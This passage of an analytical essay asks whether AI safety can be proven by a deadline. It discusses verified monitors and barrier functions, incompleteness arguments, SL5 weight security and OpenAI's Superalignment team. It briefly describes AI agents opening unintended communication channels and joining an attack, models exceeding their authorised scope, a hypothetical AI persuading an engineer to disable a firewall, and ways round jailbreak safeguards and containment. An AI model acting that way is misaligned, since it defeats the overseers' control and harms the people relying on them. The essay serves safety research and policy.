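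This is the logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It fits a project that must pass a threshold of uncertain height. When the project is far below any likely threshold, an improvement hardly changes its chance of success. A gain of 2 in log-odds always multiplies the odds by e^2, or about 7.4, but its effect on the chance of success depends on the starting point.

| Log-odds | Chance of success | Increase from the row above, in percentage points |
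|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.09% | |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.6 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4.1 |
| −1 | 27% | 22 |
| 1 | 73% | 46 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.1 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.6 |

The same gain can raise the chance of success from 0.09% to 0.67% or from 27% to 73%, depending on where the project starts. A sponsor who judged the first gain by its effect on that chance would probably cancel the project, even though the project can't reach 73% without it. Coral's conclusion is harsher. She thinks good advice might improve Mr. Topaz's odds from one in a million to one in 200,000, which still rounds to 0.0%, and she would rather help a project that starts at 15%. Whether to persist at the bottom of the curve depends on how likely further gains are.

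The flat top of the curve matters more for the three-year task. A team with a 73% chance of success may feel almost finished, but it needs three more gains of the same size to reach 99.9%. The last adds only about half a percentage point, so it can look as useless as the first gain at the bottom of the curve.

Critics of the dialogues object to how extreme Coral's odds are. Someone who gives odds of a million to one should be wrong about once in a million such judgements, and very few people have made enough predictions to know whether they are that accurate. Coral should also raise her estimate to allow for errors in her reasoning. If there is a 1% chance that she has misjudged the project and its real chance of success is 20%, the overall chance is at least 0.2%, which is 2,000 times her figure.

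This is a good objection to the numbers, and it applies equally to anyone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone. It doesn't change the shape of the curve. Optimists and pessimists disagree about where AI safety now is on the curve, and we can't determine that from the curve itself.

### What carries over to AI

The analogy between operating systems and AI holds best for what people can know about a system. Tests can miss rare behaviour that a search would find, nobody can yet define "safe" as exactly as a specification defines a kernel's correct behaviour, and nobody can read a trained network the way a programmer reads code. These difficulties exist even if the AI system isn't hostile. They strongly support the claim that, with present methods, nobody could tell by a given date whether a very capable system was safe.

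The claim that the work cannot be finished in time carries over less well to AI safety. One can estimate the labour for Linux from its number of lines of code, but alignment has no comparable measure. A modest improvement in training might be enough, or the problem might need a theory that nobody has begun to develop.

The rest depends on unsettled facts about AI. More capable systems may search for ways around their constraints more persistently than the July agents did, or better training may largely stop them from searching. Some failures will probably be survivable, but nobody knows whether the first really serious one will be. If training does largely stop the searching and the first really serious failure is survivable, the analogy fails where it matters most. An unproved operating system with tens of millions of lines of code almost certainly has a flaw an attacker could find, but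 an AI system could be safe even if nobody could prove it.

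## Whether AI systems could carry proofs of safety

Some researchers want AI systems to come with proofs of safety, much as seL4 comes with a proof that its code meets its specification. If they succeeded with a very capable system, premise 6 would fail, because the system's developers could guarantee its safety and know they had done so. The main proposals mostly call for proofs about the code an AI system writes or the machinery that carries out its decisions, rather than about a large neural network itself.

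### A clever prover and a simple checker

The boldest proposal is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which would apply proof checking to AI safety. Proof assistants already do this for software, using a simple checker that rejects a bad proof no matter who wrote it. Even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem, so people could have an AI system they don't trust write the proofs.

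The AI system would first discover a useful algorithm. People would write the specification, with AI helping to make it complete, and the system would then produce a program and a proof that the program meets it. A program that comes with such a proof is called *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Powerful computers would refuse to run any program without an acceptable proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want similar checks in chip factories, drones and DNA-synthesis machines, so that terrorists who used AI to design and spread a virus would fail at every stage.

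They expect that the programs people finally run will mostly be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. A network would learn the skill, and other AI tools would translate what it had learned into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automatic method for analyzing a network that had learned to add numbers and producing a Python program that did the same. His group then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He called this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition and a short algorithm, but nobody knows whether a large language model's abilities can be reduced to a program that people could prove anything useful about.

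Tegmark and Omohundro put off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with easier ones. They think it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That requirement is easy to state, but it leaves out many attacks. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, and one who learns a key from cache timing may never need to log in.

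### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put this proposal and several others into one framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the seventeen authors. A guaranteed safe AI system needs three things besides the AI:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
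- a *verifier*, which produces evidence, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The strongest evidence in the framework is a proof that covers every input. Weaker evidence can be a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. Only the proof would satisfy the three-year task, because the other two allow some failures.

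The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should also allow for more than can really happen, so that its errors are conservative. This is the same requirement as M ⊆ N for operating systems, except that N must describe part of the physical world as well as a computer.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot replace such a model. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may do worse later if other drivers learn to push in front of it. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, though AI systems, unlike bridges exposed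 to wind and water, also have to withstand people who deliberately look for weaknesses.

### A car that must not hit a wall

Suppose that a neural network drives a car along a straight track towards a wall. The car is *d* metres from the wall, moves at *v* metres per second and never reverses. Under full braking it slows by *b* metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. The safe region contains all states in which the car still has room to stop:

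*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) ≥ 0.

Engineers call *h* a barrier function. At regular intervals of *τ* seconds, the network proposes an acceleration *a*. A simple program called a monitor calculates what the speed and distance would be at the end of the interval,

*v*′ = *v* + *aτ* and *d*′ = *d* − *vτ* − *aτ*²/2,

and accepts the proposal only if *d*′ ≥ *v*′²/(2*b*). Otherwise a backup controller brakes fully.

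The proof uses an invariant, like the proof about the copying routine, and here the invariant is *h* ≥ 0. It holds at the start if the car begins with enough room. If the monitor accepts a proposal, *h* is still at least zero afterwards, because that is what the monitor checked. If the backup controller brakes, then *a* = −*b* and

*h*′ = *d* − *vτ* + *bτ*²/2 − (*v* − *bτ*)²/(2*b*) = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) = *h*,

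so braking leaves *h* unchanged. Therefore *h* never falls below zero, and neither does *d*, which means that the car never hits the wall.

For example, let *b* be 8 and *τ* a tenth of a second, and let the car be 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It needs 25 metres to stop. The network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the car would be 27.99 metres from the wall and need 25.50 metres to stop, so the monitor allows it. When the network proposes the same acceleration again, the car would have 25.96 metres left and need 26.01. The monitor blocks this, and the car brakes and stops about two and a half metres from the wall.

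The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for a badly trained network and even for one that is trying to crash. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme, describes the same arrangement of main controller, monitor and backup. For systems with more complicated motion, the programme hopes to train neural networks to find suitable barrier functions, since checking a function is much easier than finding one.

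But the proof assumes that the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, that the sensors are right and that the wall does not move. If the track is wet and the brakes deliver only 4, the car in the example hits the wall at about 49 km/h, even though every step of the proof is correct. The designer can assume a *b* of 4 from the start, but the car must then keep 50 metres clear at 20 metres per second, even on dry days. Allowing for ice, with a *b* of 1, raises this to 200 metres. The specification also covers only the wall, and on a public road sudden braking might cause a lorry to hit the car from behind.

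The method also needs a backup action that is always safe. Stopping is safe for a car on an empty track, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and switching off an AI system that balances a power grid might cause a blackout.

### What the programmes had delivered by late 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, founded the program. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to try to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

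Both aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped selecting a team that would have received £18 million to develop the machine-learning part. Ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The money went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

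Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million for three to six teams that will use AI to build security components with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and professional attackers will test the results. The programme's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* says the programme intends to find out whether the tools are ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs. In December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still said that the winners of its first cybersecurity call would be announced "in the coming months".

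By late 2026, the programme had funded theory and tools but was still looking for its main demonstrations. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027, slightly longer than the operating-system team has. The change of plan is sensible, and a verified firewall would be valuable, but the proof would cover ordinary software and leave the original question about AI systems largely open. DARPA, which ran HACMS, is trying a different route with CLARA, a programme that combines machine learning with logical reasoning whose steps people can verify. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reported its launch in February, when DARPA was still inviting proposals.

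### Vassilev's theorem

Other researchers argue that the whole effort must fail for mathematical reasons. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, published the most prominent argument in *IEEE Security and Privacy* in May 2026. According to NIST, the argument implies that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(*x*) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that any sound proof system can establish high complexity only up to some limit. Suppose such a system could prove K(*x*) > 1,000,000 for some string *x*. Then a program could search through all possible proofs until it found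 a proof that some string has complexity above 1,000,000, and print that string. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 bits to write, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. So a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies this to the prompts that a company's policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with a harmless introduction. His theorem states that for any program that checks proofs about these prompts, there is some truth the program can never confirm. He concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

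The conclusion doesn't follow. The unprovable truth in his proof is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than *n* bits. This concerns how far the prompt can be compressed and has nothing to do with whether it is harmful. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the request's Kolmogorov complexity. A chatbot that answers only a thousand approved questions blocks every other prompt, regardless of what its designers can't prove. Such a chatbot isn't very useful, but the theorem would rule it out if NIST's interpretation were correct.

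Vassilev also assumes at first that prompts can be of any length, then gives a second version for real systems, which accept only finitely many prompts. In principle, a finite table could list the right decision for each of them. As Vassilev points out, there are far too many prompts for anyone to test, but testing them all would be logically possible with enough resources.

His practical claim may well be true of general-purpose chatbots. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and no filter can always distinguish them. The evidence for the claim is the long record of successful attacks, which does not depend on the theorem. Vassilev says his proof gives attackers no method for constructing an attack. He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the defences and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds,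 so that attacks take more resources than attackers have.

### Hasan's theorem

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and treats individual decisions. A string *x* records the situation, what the AI system did and the policy it had to follow. P(*x*) means that the action complied. Hasan assumes that compliant records are plentiful enough to include some of very high complexity. The theorem states that, for every sufficiently large *n*, a given proof system cannot prove any statement of the form

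P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*.

This is correct, for the reason Chaitin gave. But the statement is unprovable only because of its second half, the claim about *x*'s complexity. Hasan infers that no verifier can certify every compliant decision above a certain complexity, which would require P(*x*) alone to be unprovable.

The car is a counterexample. Suppose its sensor reports the distance to the wall with a million random decimal places. The record of this decision is then extremely complex, and no ordinary proof system could prove that it is. The monitor can still check whether the decision was safe by comparing *v*²/(2*b*) with the distance, and the same calculation works for every record, however complex.

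Hasan doesn't conclude that safe AI is impossible either. The paper recommends attaching a proof to each decision, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want. But some fixed checker must accept those proofs too, and if no proof of P(*x*) existed for a complex decision, there would be nothing to attach.

### The "Alignment Trap"

A *policy* is a rule that gives an AI system's action for every input. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) shows that deciding whether an arbitrary policy is safe on all inputs is coNP-complete. One input that leads to harm is enough to prove a policy unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a policy is safe. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of a coNP-complete problem in a reasonable time.

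The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that acts safely exactly when its input makes the formula true. The policy is safe on all inputs only if the formula is always true, so a fast test for safety would also be a fast test for whether any given formula is always true. For a formula with 300 true-or-false variables, trying every input would take 2^300 steps, or about 2 × 10^90.

Yao assumes that the AI system is flexible enough to represent such formulas and that safety must hold for every input. Both assumptions are reasonable here. If the usual belief about coNP is correct, the theorem rules out a fast test that works for every policy. A particular policy may still be easy to verify, as with the monitored car. Engineers also check chip designs with solvers for the same class of logical problems, even though those solvers would fail on the hardest cases.

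Yao replies that the worst case matters for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong aims will search for situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand that a policy be safe on its worst *input*, but the theorem is about the worst *policy* that anyone might hand to the verifier. Developers can choose a policy that is easier to check and reject any that comes without a proof. This rule would also exclude another of Yao's examples, a policy with a cryptographically hidden back door, because nobody could supply a valid proof that it is safe, even if nobody can find the back door.

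The paper also argues that safe neural networks occupy zero volume among all possible settings of the weights, so training would almost never find them. This assumes that for every safe network, some tiny change to the weights would make it unsafe. In the car, no change to the weights can cause a collision, because the monitor is between the network and the wheels. Yao's own experiment is less discouraging than the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of harm below 1%.

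The paper calls perfectly safe machine learning logically impossible, but it ends with three options, one of which is to limit AI systems to abilities that people can verify.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's and Gödel's theorems to general AI systems. As with kernels, the theorems rule out a universal test but not a proof about a particular system designed to be provable. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, but accepts that one can verify a noughts-and-crosses program. None of these results shows where verification becomes impossible on the range from that program to a superintelligence.

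### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises an objection that better logic can't remove. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need very accurate data about the present state of the world to derive a strong guarantee. In the car example, one wrong number for the strength of the brakes made a correct proof worthless.

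Tegmark and Omohundro's virus scenario has the same problem on a much larger scale. They want a molecule-design system to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Proving that a new molecule is safe would require a model of how it behaves in every kind of human body, and no such model exists.

Supporters of verification answer that they can use a cautious model, as with the wet track, or a range of models, and prove that the system is safe in all of them. Ammann's programme would also compare the model with sensor readings while the system is running, so that people notice when the two disagree. These are good engineering methods and would have prevented many accidents. They work best where people already know the limits of what can happen, as with brakes. For a new virus, a model that allowed for everything we don't know would probably rule out most of medicine.

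Another answer is to specify something easier. A DNA-synthesis machine could run only orders that a licensing body had signed and that matched no sequence on a list of known pathogens. Signatures and sequences are strings of symbols, so a proof about the machine's software needs no biology. These checks would stop an unlicensed group from printing a listed virus on that machine, but they would not stop a licensed laboratory from making something dangerous that nobody had listed.

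Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a wider portfolio but thinks many papers claim too much for it. That seems right. The weaker specifications are useful, but it would be a mistake to describe what they provide as a proof that AI is safe.

### What could exist within three years

Proofs about ordinary software are becoming much quicker to produce. Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove cryptographic properties of parts of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app in four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The project didn't cover the whole app, people reviewed the key stages, and earlier verification by the Signal Foundation sped up the work. Still, the result makes ARIA's eight-week cycles look realistic for small components.

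By the end of 2029, AI companies could plausibly have formally verified barriers around their systems, such as a firewall or a small kernel that keeps agents apart. These would guard against an AI escaping, or someone stealing a model, through a flaw in the verified software. In July, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate that their developers hadn't intended. A proof of separation could rule out such channels, as long as the formal model it relied on included every resource the agents shared.

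Monitored controllers for vehicles, robots and industrial machines are also realistic where people understand the physics and a safe backup exists. They would prevent collisions, overheating and similar accidents under the conditions the physical model covers. People could require AI-written code for important tasks to carry proofs, which would guard against mistakes and back doors that violate the specification.

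A guarantee for a general assistant that talks to people and acts on the internet is much less likely by then. It would need a specification of harm and a model of how people respond to what they read, and no programme described here has either. The proofs would therefore not cover fraud, manipulation, dangerous scientific advice or an AI system gradually gaining power by permitted means. For example, a firewall that worked exactly as proved would still deliver an email in which an AI system persuaded an engineer to switch the firewall off.

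## Setting a date or setting conditions

AI companies will keep building and releasing general assistants whether or not anyone can prove them safe. If no one can promise to guarantee safety by a given date, the people in charge can either stick to the date and accept weaker evidence, or wait for better evidence without knowing how long it will take. The right choice depends partly on where the date comes from.

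### Where deadlines come from

A deadline that a team sets for itself is useful because people hire staff and order equipment to meet it. But the team can also drop the deadline, and missing it may cause nothing worse than embarrassment.

Rivals can impose a deadline too. If a competitor will release a dangerous system in March, a safety method ready in June comes too late.

Other dates can move if the people who control them agree. A company can postpone a launch, and rivals can agree to wait for one another. The three-year task treats its date as fixed, which is reasonable in a thought experiment but could be a serious mistake in practice, because people who believe a date is fixed have little reason to try to move it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that leaders who expect a contest for superintelligence to end within a few years could rationalise almost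 anything to win it. His evidence that AI would progress slowly is now out of date, but the warning doesn't depend on it.

### OpenAI's four years

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company had no way to steer or control a superintelligent AI system. The team was to solve the main technical problems within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

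The team planned to align a superintelligence indirectly, by building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, running it on a very large scale, and using it to align stronger systems step by step. Because the first such system would have to be trustworthy, the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, and automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would then test whether these methods caught models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

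A footnote explained that, to succeed, the team had to produce evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. The operating-system team has a similar obligation on its last day.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after ten months, when both leaders had resigned. It moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

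About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised computing power (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to him. One source said nobody had defined the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the rest at the end.

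The team published a paper in December 2023 about using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. After Leike left, OpenAI's leaders put more emphasis on testing the models they were developing than on theories about future ones. Fortune (2024) reported that more of the company's safety researchers had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman.

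This shows how fragile a self-imposed deadline can be. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, so keeping the promise took sixteen favorable decisions over four years. If each decision had an independent 95% chance of being favorable, there was only a 44% chance that all sixteen would be. The episode doesn't show that alignment takes longer than four years, because the team had about a fifth of that time and, if the sources are right, much less of the computing power.

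### Security Level 5

The other case is closer to the operating-system task. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads Palisade Research, says his group needed only a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights are public.

A RAND report on protecting weights (Nevo et al., 2024) defined five levels of security. Security Level 5 (SL5) is for a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 people who are years ahead of public knowledge and have years to work, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. RAND's requirements for SL5 include a completely isolated network for storing weights, formal verification of key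 hardware and eight independent layers of security. RAND said reaching this level was "currently not possible".

The five-year estimate mentioned earlier comes from Ladish's February 2024 talk, *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, given when RAND had published only a short interim report. He said that, according to RAND, some of the research might take up to five years. He hoped this was wrong, and guessed that the work would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. The full report's conclusion says only that some of the measures may require years.

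Others have named shorter periods. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, proposed a US government programme of two to three years, though the full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in May 2025 that it wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). She thought they would need it in one or two, and that the effort was "probably about three years late". These figures are goals and expert guesses, and are much less well supported than the estimates for Linux, which are at least based on the recorded labour on seL4.

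By late 2026 a draft standard and a design existed, but companies still had to build most of what SL5 requires. The Task Force's draft, published in March, covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, special chips and the vetting of staff. Companies should be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, whether long-distance network links can withstand attack by a state, and whether anybody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has designed to sabotage a model. The draft treats a misaligned AI system as a kind of disloyal insider but includes no measures specifically against one.

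In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented a design for SL5 data centres that "can be built today with proven technologies". The design does not completely reverse the 2024 report, because these centres would have a smaller job. They would run trained models, with fixed software and little connection to the outside world. The small proved kernel also became feasible because it had less to do. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants detailed design and prototypes to begin.

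Government standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's July workshop included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for Level 3 (NIST, 2026). Days later, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft study of the threats to AI data centres, and invited comments until late September.

### Why a fixed date rewards declaring success

Suppose 100 projects reach their deadlines and ten have succeeded. If nobody can check, all 100 can announce success, and the public learns nothing from an announcement, since the chance that it is true is still 10%. If an outside reviewer passes every real success and catches 80% of the failures, 18 false announcements remain, and the chance that an announcement is true rises to 10/28, or 36%. To raise it above 90%, the reviewer has to catch about 99% of the failures.

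The teams needn't be dishonest. People who have worked for three years towards a date usually want to believe that they have met it, and their sponsors want to hear it. Let *B* be what the team gains by announcing success, *L* what it loses if somebody exposes the claim as false, and *d* the chance of exposure. A team that has failed still does better by announcing success whenever

(1 − *d*)*B* > *dL*.

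If *d* is 5%, the loss has to be more than 19 times the gain before honesty is the better choice. For a security claim, *d* may well be low. Ladish says most attacks by states go undetected, which he infers from comparing leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets with the break-ins that have become public.

A vague goal makes this worse. A system meets RAND's definition of SL5 if it can plausibly be claimed to stop *most* top-priority operations, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes security that can withstand the most capable states. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the measures for SL3 were already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top states. A company that needed an endorsement by its deadline could probably find a respected expert to give one.

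Dates work better for things that people can check. An inspector can see whether a data centre has a shielded room. A company could partly check the Task Force's promise to switch SL5 on within six months by holding a drill. A sponsor can therefore set dates for the building work and the drills, but make the use of a dangerous model depend on evidence.

### Releasing only when conditions are met

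A developer can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the main claim might be that nobody can copy a model's weights out of a data centre over the network. The argument would be that data leaves through a single link, which is too slow to carry the weights in the time available. The evidence would include the wiring plans, measurements of the link and a proof about the program that controls it. A reviewer can challenge each part separately and ask, for instance, whether a maintenance engineer ever connects a laptop.

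If a developer sets conditions for release, nobody has to predict how long safety research will take, because the developer delays the release until it has the evidence. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Failing a test is a reasonable ground for stopping a release, but a model that passes may still be unsafe, for the same reasons that testing was insufficient for the operating system.

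Conditions can also be too weak. In the IFP essay, Nevo points out that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level doesn't protect against organised cybercriminals. A company that writes its own conditions can relax them when they become inconvenient, so someone outside the company needs the power to refuse.

A more basic problem is that a condition on *release* may apply too late. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to create more value by doing AI research inside the company than by serving customers. The first critical try could then happen in a company's own data centre, months before anyone proposed to release the model. To guard against this, the conditions have to cover internal use and perhaps training too.

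### Buying time

If the evidence isn't ready, the developers could all slow down. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. Evaluators can make a delay easier to verify, but they don't slow development by themselves.

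The usual objection to waiting is that a careful company will lose to a careless one. Nevo makes this point about security, arguing that a company that spends heavily on protecting its models falls behind competitors that don't, and that it bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages a model. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that a company that knew how to make its system safe, and only needed more time, could still rush ahead out of fear of its rivals.

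A simple calculation shows when another year is worth this risk. Let *p*₀ be a project's chance of success if it goes ahead now, *p*₁ its chance after one more year, and *r* the chance that a rival goes first during that year. Assume, pessimistically, that the rival always fails and that nobody can undo the failure. Waiting then improves the overall chance only if

(1 − *r*)*p*₁ > *p*₀.

The table uses a 10% chance that a rival goes first.

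| Chance now | Chance after one more year | Overall chance if the project waits | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.99% | −0.01 |
| 30% | 55% | 49.5% | +19.5 |
| 97% | 98% | 88.2% | −8.8 |

The extra year makes almost no difference when the chance of success is low and flat, but it makes a very large difference when the chance is rising steeply. A project that is almost certain to succeed loses by waiting, because the risk from the rival is greater than the remaining gain. If an agreement between the companies reduced *r* from 10% to 1%, the last project would break even at 97% and the middle one would reach 54%. The best argument for coordination is that it makes delay less risky for everyone who would benefit from waiting.

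The first row covers only one year, so it doesn't show that early delay is pointless. Suppose a project starts with log-odds of success of −5 and gains 1 a year. On the logistic curve, its chance of success rises from 0.7% to 1.8% in the first year and from 27% to 50% in the fifth. With a 10% risk from rivals each year, it has a 59% chance of getting through all five years, so its overall chance of success is about 30%, more than forty times what it would have been if the project had gone ahead at once.

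If the log-odds don't improve, five years of waiting achieve nothing, so delay helps only if people use the time for work that gets them closer to a solution. This is one reason the lost computing power at OpenAI matters. Kannegieter similarly values extra years for the work they allow, such as technical alignment research and building trust between governments. But nobody knows the real values of *p*₀, *p*₁ and *r*, and people often disagree about delay because they estimate these values differently.

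Better security can also give developers more time. Thiergart doesn't think any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but strong containment might stop a dangerous model from copying itself elsewhere or taking over its data centre immediately, while developers look for something better. Security would also make it harder for rivals to catch up by stealing the leader's weights.

### Living with insecure systems

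Demanding a guarantee may be the mistake. Odlyzko (2010), in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, noticed that specialists had predicted a giant computer disaster for decades, but none had come, and the economy had done very well with terribly insecure computers. He concluded that people cannot build secure systems and would not accept them anyway, because they want more flexibility than a formal system allows. Security is only a means to other goals, and society already lives with other risks, such as car accidents and hurricanes.

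His explanation is that computers are embedded in a slower world of laws, banks and personal contacts. A signature on a fax is easy to forge, but one forged fax seldom does much harm, because it usually accompanies phone calls, meetings and bank transfers that would have to be consistent with it. Criminals also make mistakes, and large frauds need accomplices to launder the money, which creates more chances for error. Where computers make attacks too fast and cheap, society slows things down. Electronic voting machines with a paper record, for example, are less convenient than purely electronic ones, but officials can recount the paper.

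Odlyzko therefore recommends that engineers "build dirty", with many different components that check one another, logs that an attacker can't erase, and code that is deliberately hard to read. This is the opposite of the clean, small design that made seL4 provable.

Events since 2010 mostly support him about ordinary computers. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage, by RAND's estimate. Both attacks were serious, but the world recovered fairly quickly.

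Odlyzko's argument is much weaker against AI systems, because it depends on attackers being human. He observes that many well-known weaknesses go unexploited for a long time because attackers have limited resources. Thousands of copies of a capable model would have far more time to try them. They also need fewer human accomplices, and in the July incident hundreds of agents joined an attack within hours. Society also has to survive the first failure of a given kind before it can learn to cope with others like it.

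Some of his methods still apply. The SL5 draft requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of a data centre that holds the weights, which slows an attacker down even if every other defence has failed. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is a million bits a second, copying them takes about 93 days, which gives the defenders plenty of time to notice. But the limit doesn't protect small secrets. Thiergart says a valuable idea for training a model may fit into a couple of lines of code, and at that rate 1,000 characters would get out in less than a hundredth of a second.

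Apostol Vassilev's advice to keep searching for attacks and updating the defences is also sensible, whether or not one accepts his theorem. How well it works depends mainly on how quickly defenders find and fix flaws. Suppose people discover new attacks on an AI system at random times, on average one every 30 days. If the defenders take eight days to notice each attack, as OpenAI did in July, and two weeks to repair the flaw, as open-source maintainers did on average with the serious bugs Anthropic reported, each attack is usable for 22 days. The average number of attacks usable at any moment is then 22/30, or about 0.73, and the chance that none is usable is e^−0.73, or about 48%.

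If the defenders reduce the 22 days to three, the chance rises to 90%. But if AI also lets attackers find new methods ten times as fast, it falls to 37%. Monitoring and updating is therefore a good way to run a system whose failures people can repair, but the defenders have to keep getting faster as the attackers do.

### Letting AI do the safety research

The OpenAI team that proposed an automated alignment researcher no longer exists, but the idea is still in use. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* says that every AI company's plan for alignment now depends on using AI to do the work.

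The plan could supply a huge amount of research labour. Superalignment's 25 people would have done 100 person-years of work in four years. If a model were as good at research as they were, 10,000 copies could do the same amount in less than four days. The actual time saved would be smaller, since many experiments have to wait for a large model to train. Still, if alignment is mainly short of researchers' time, no other approach can provide as much of it before a deadline.

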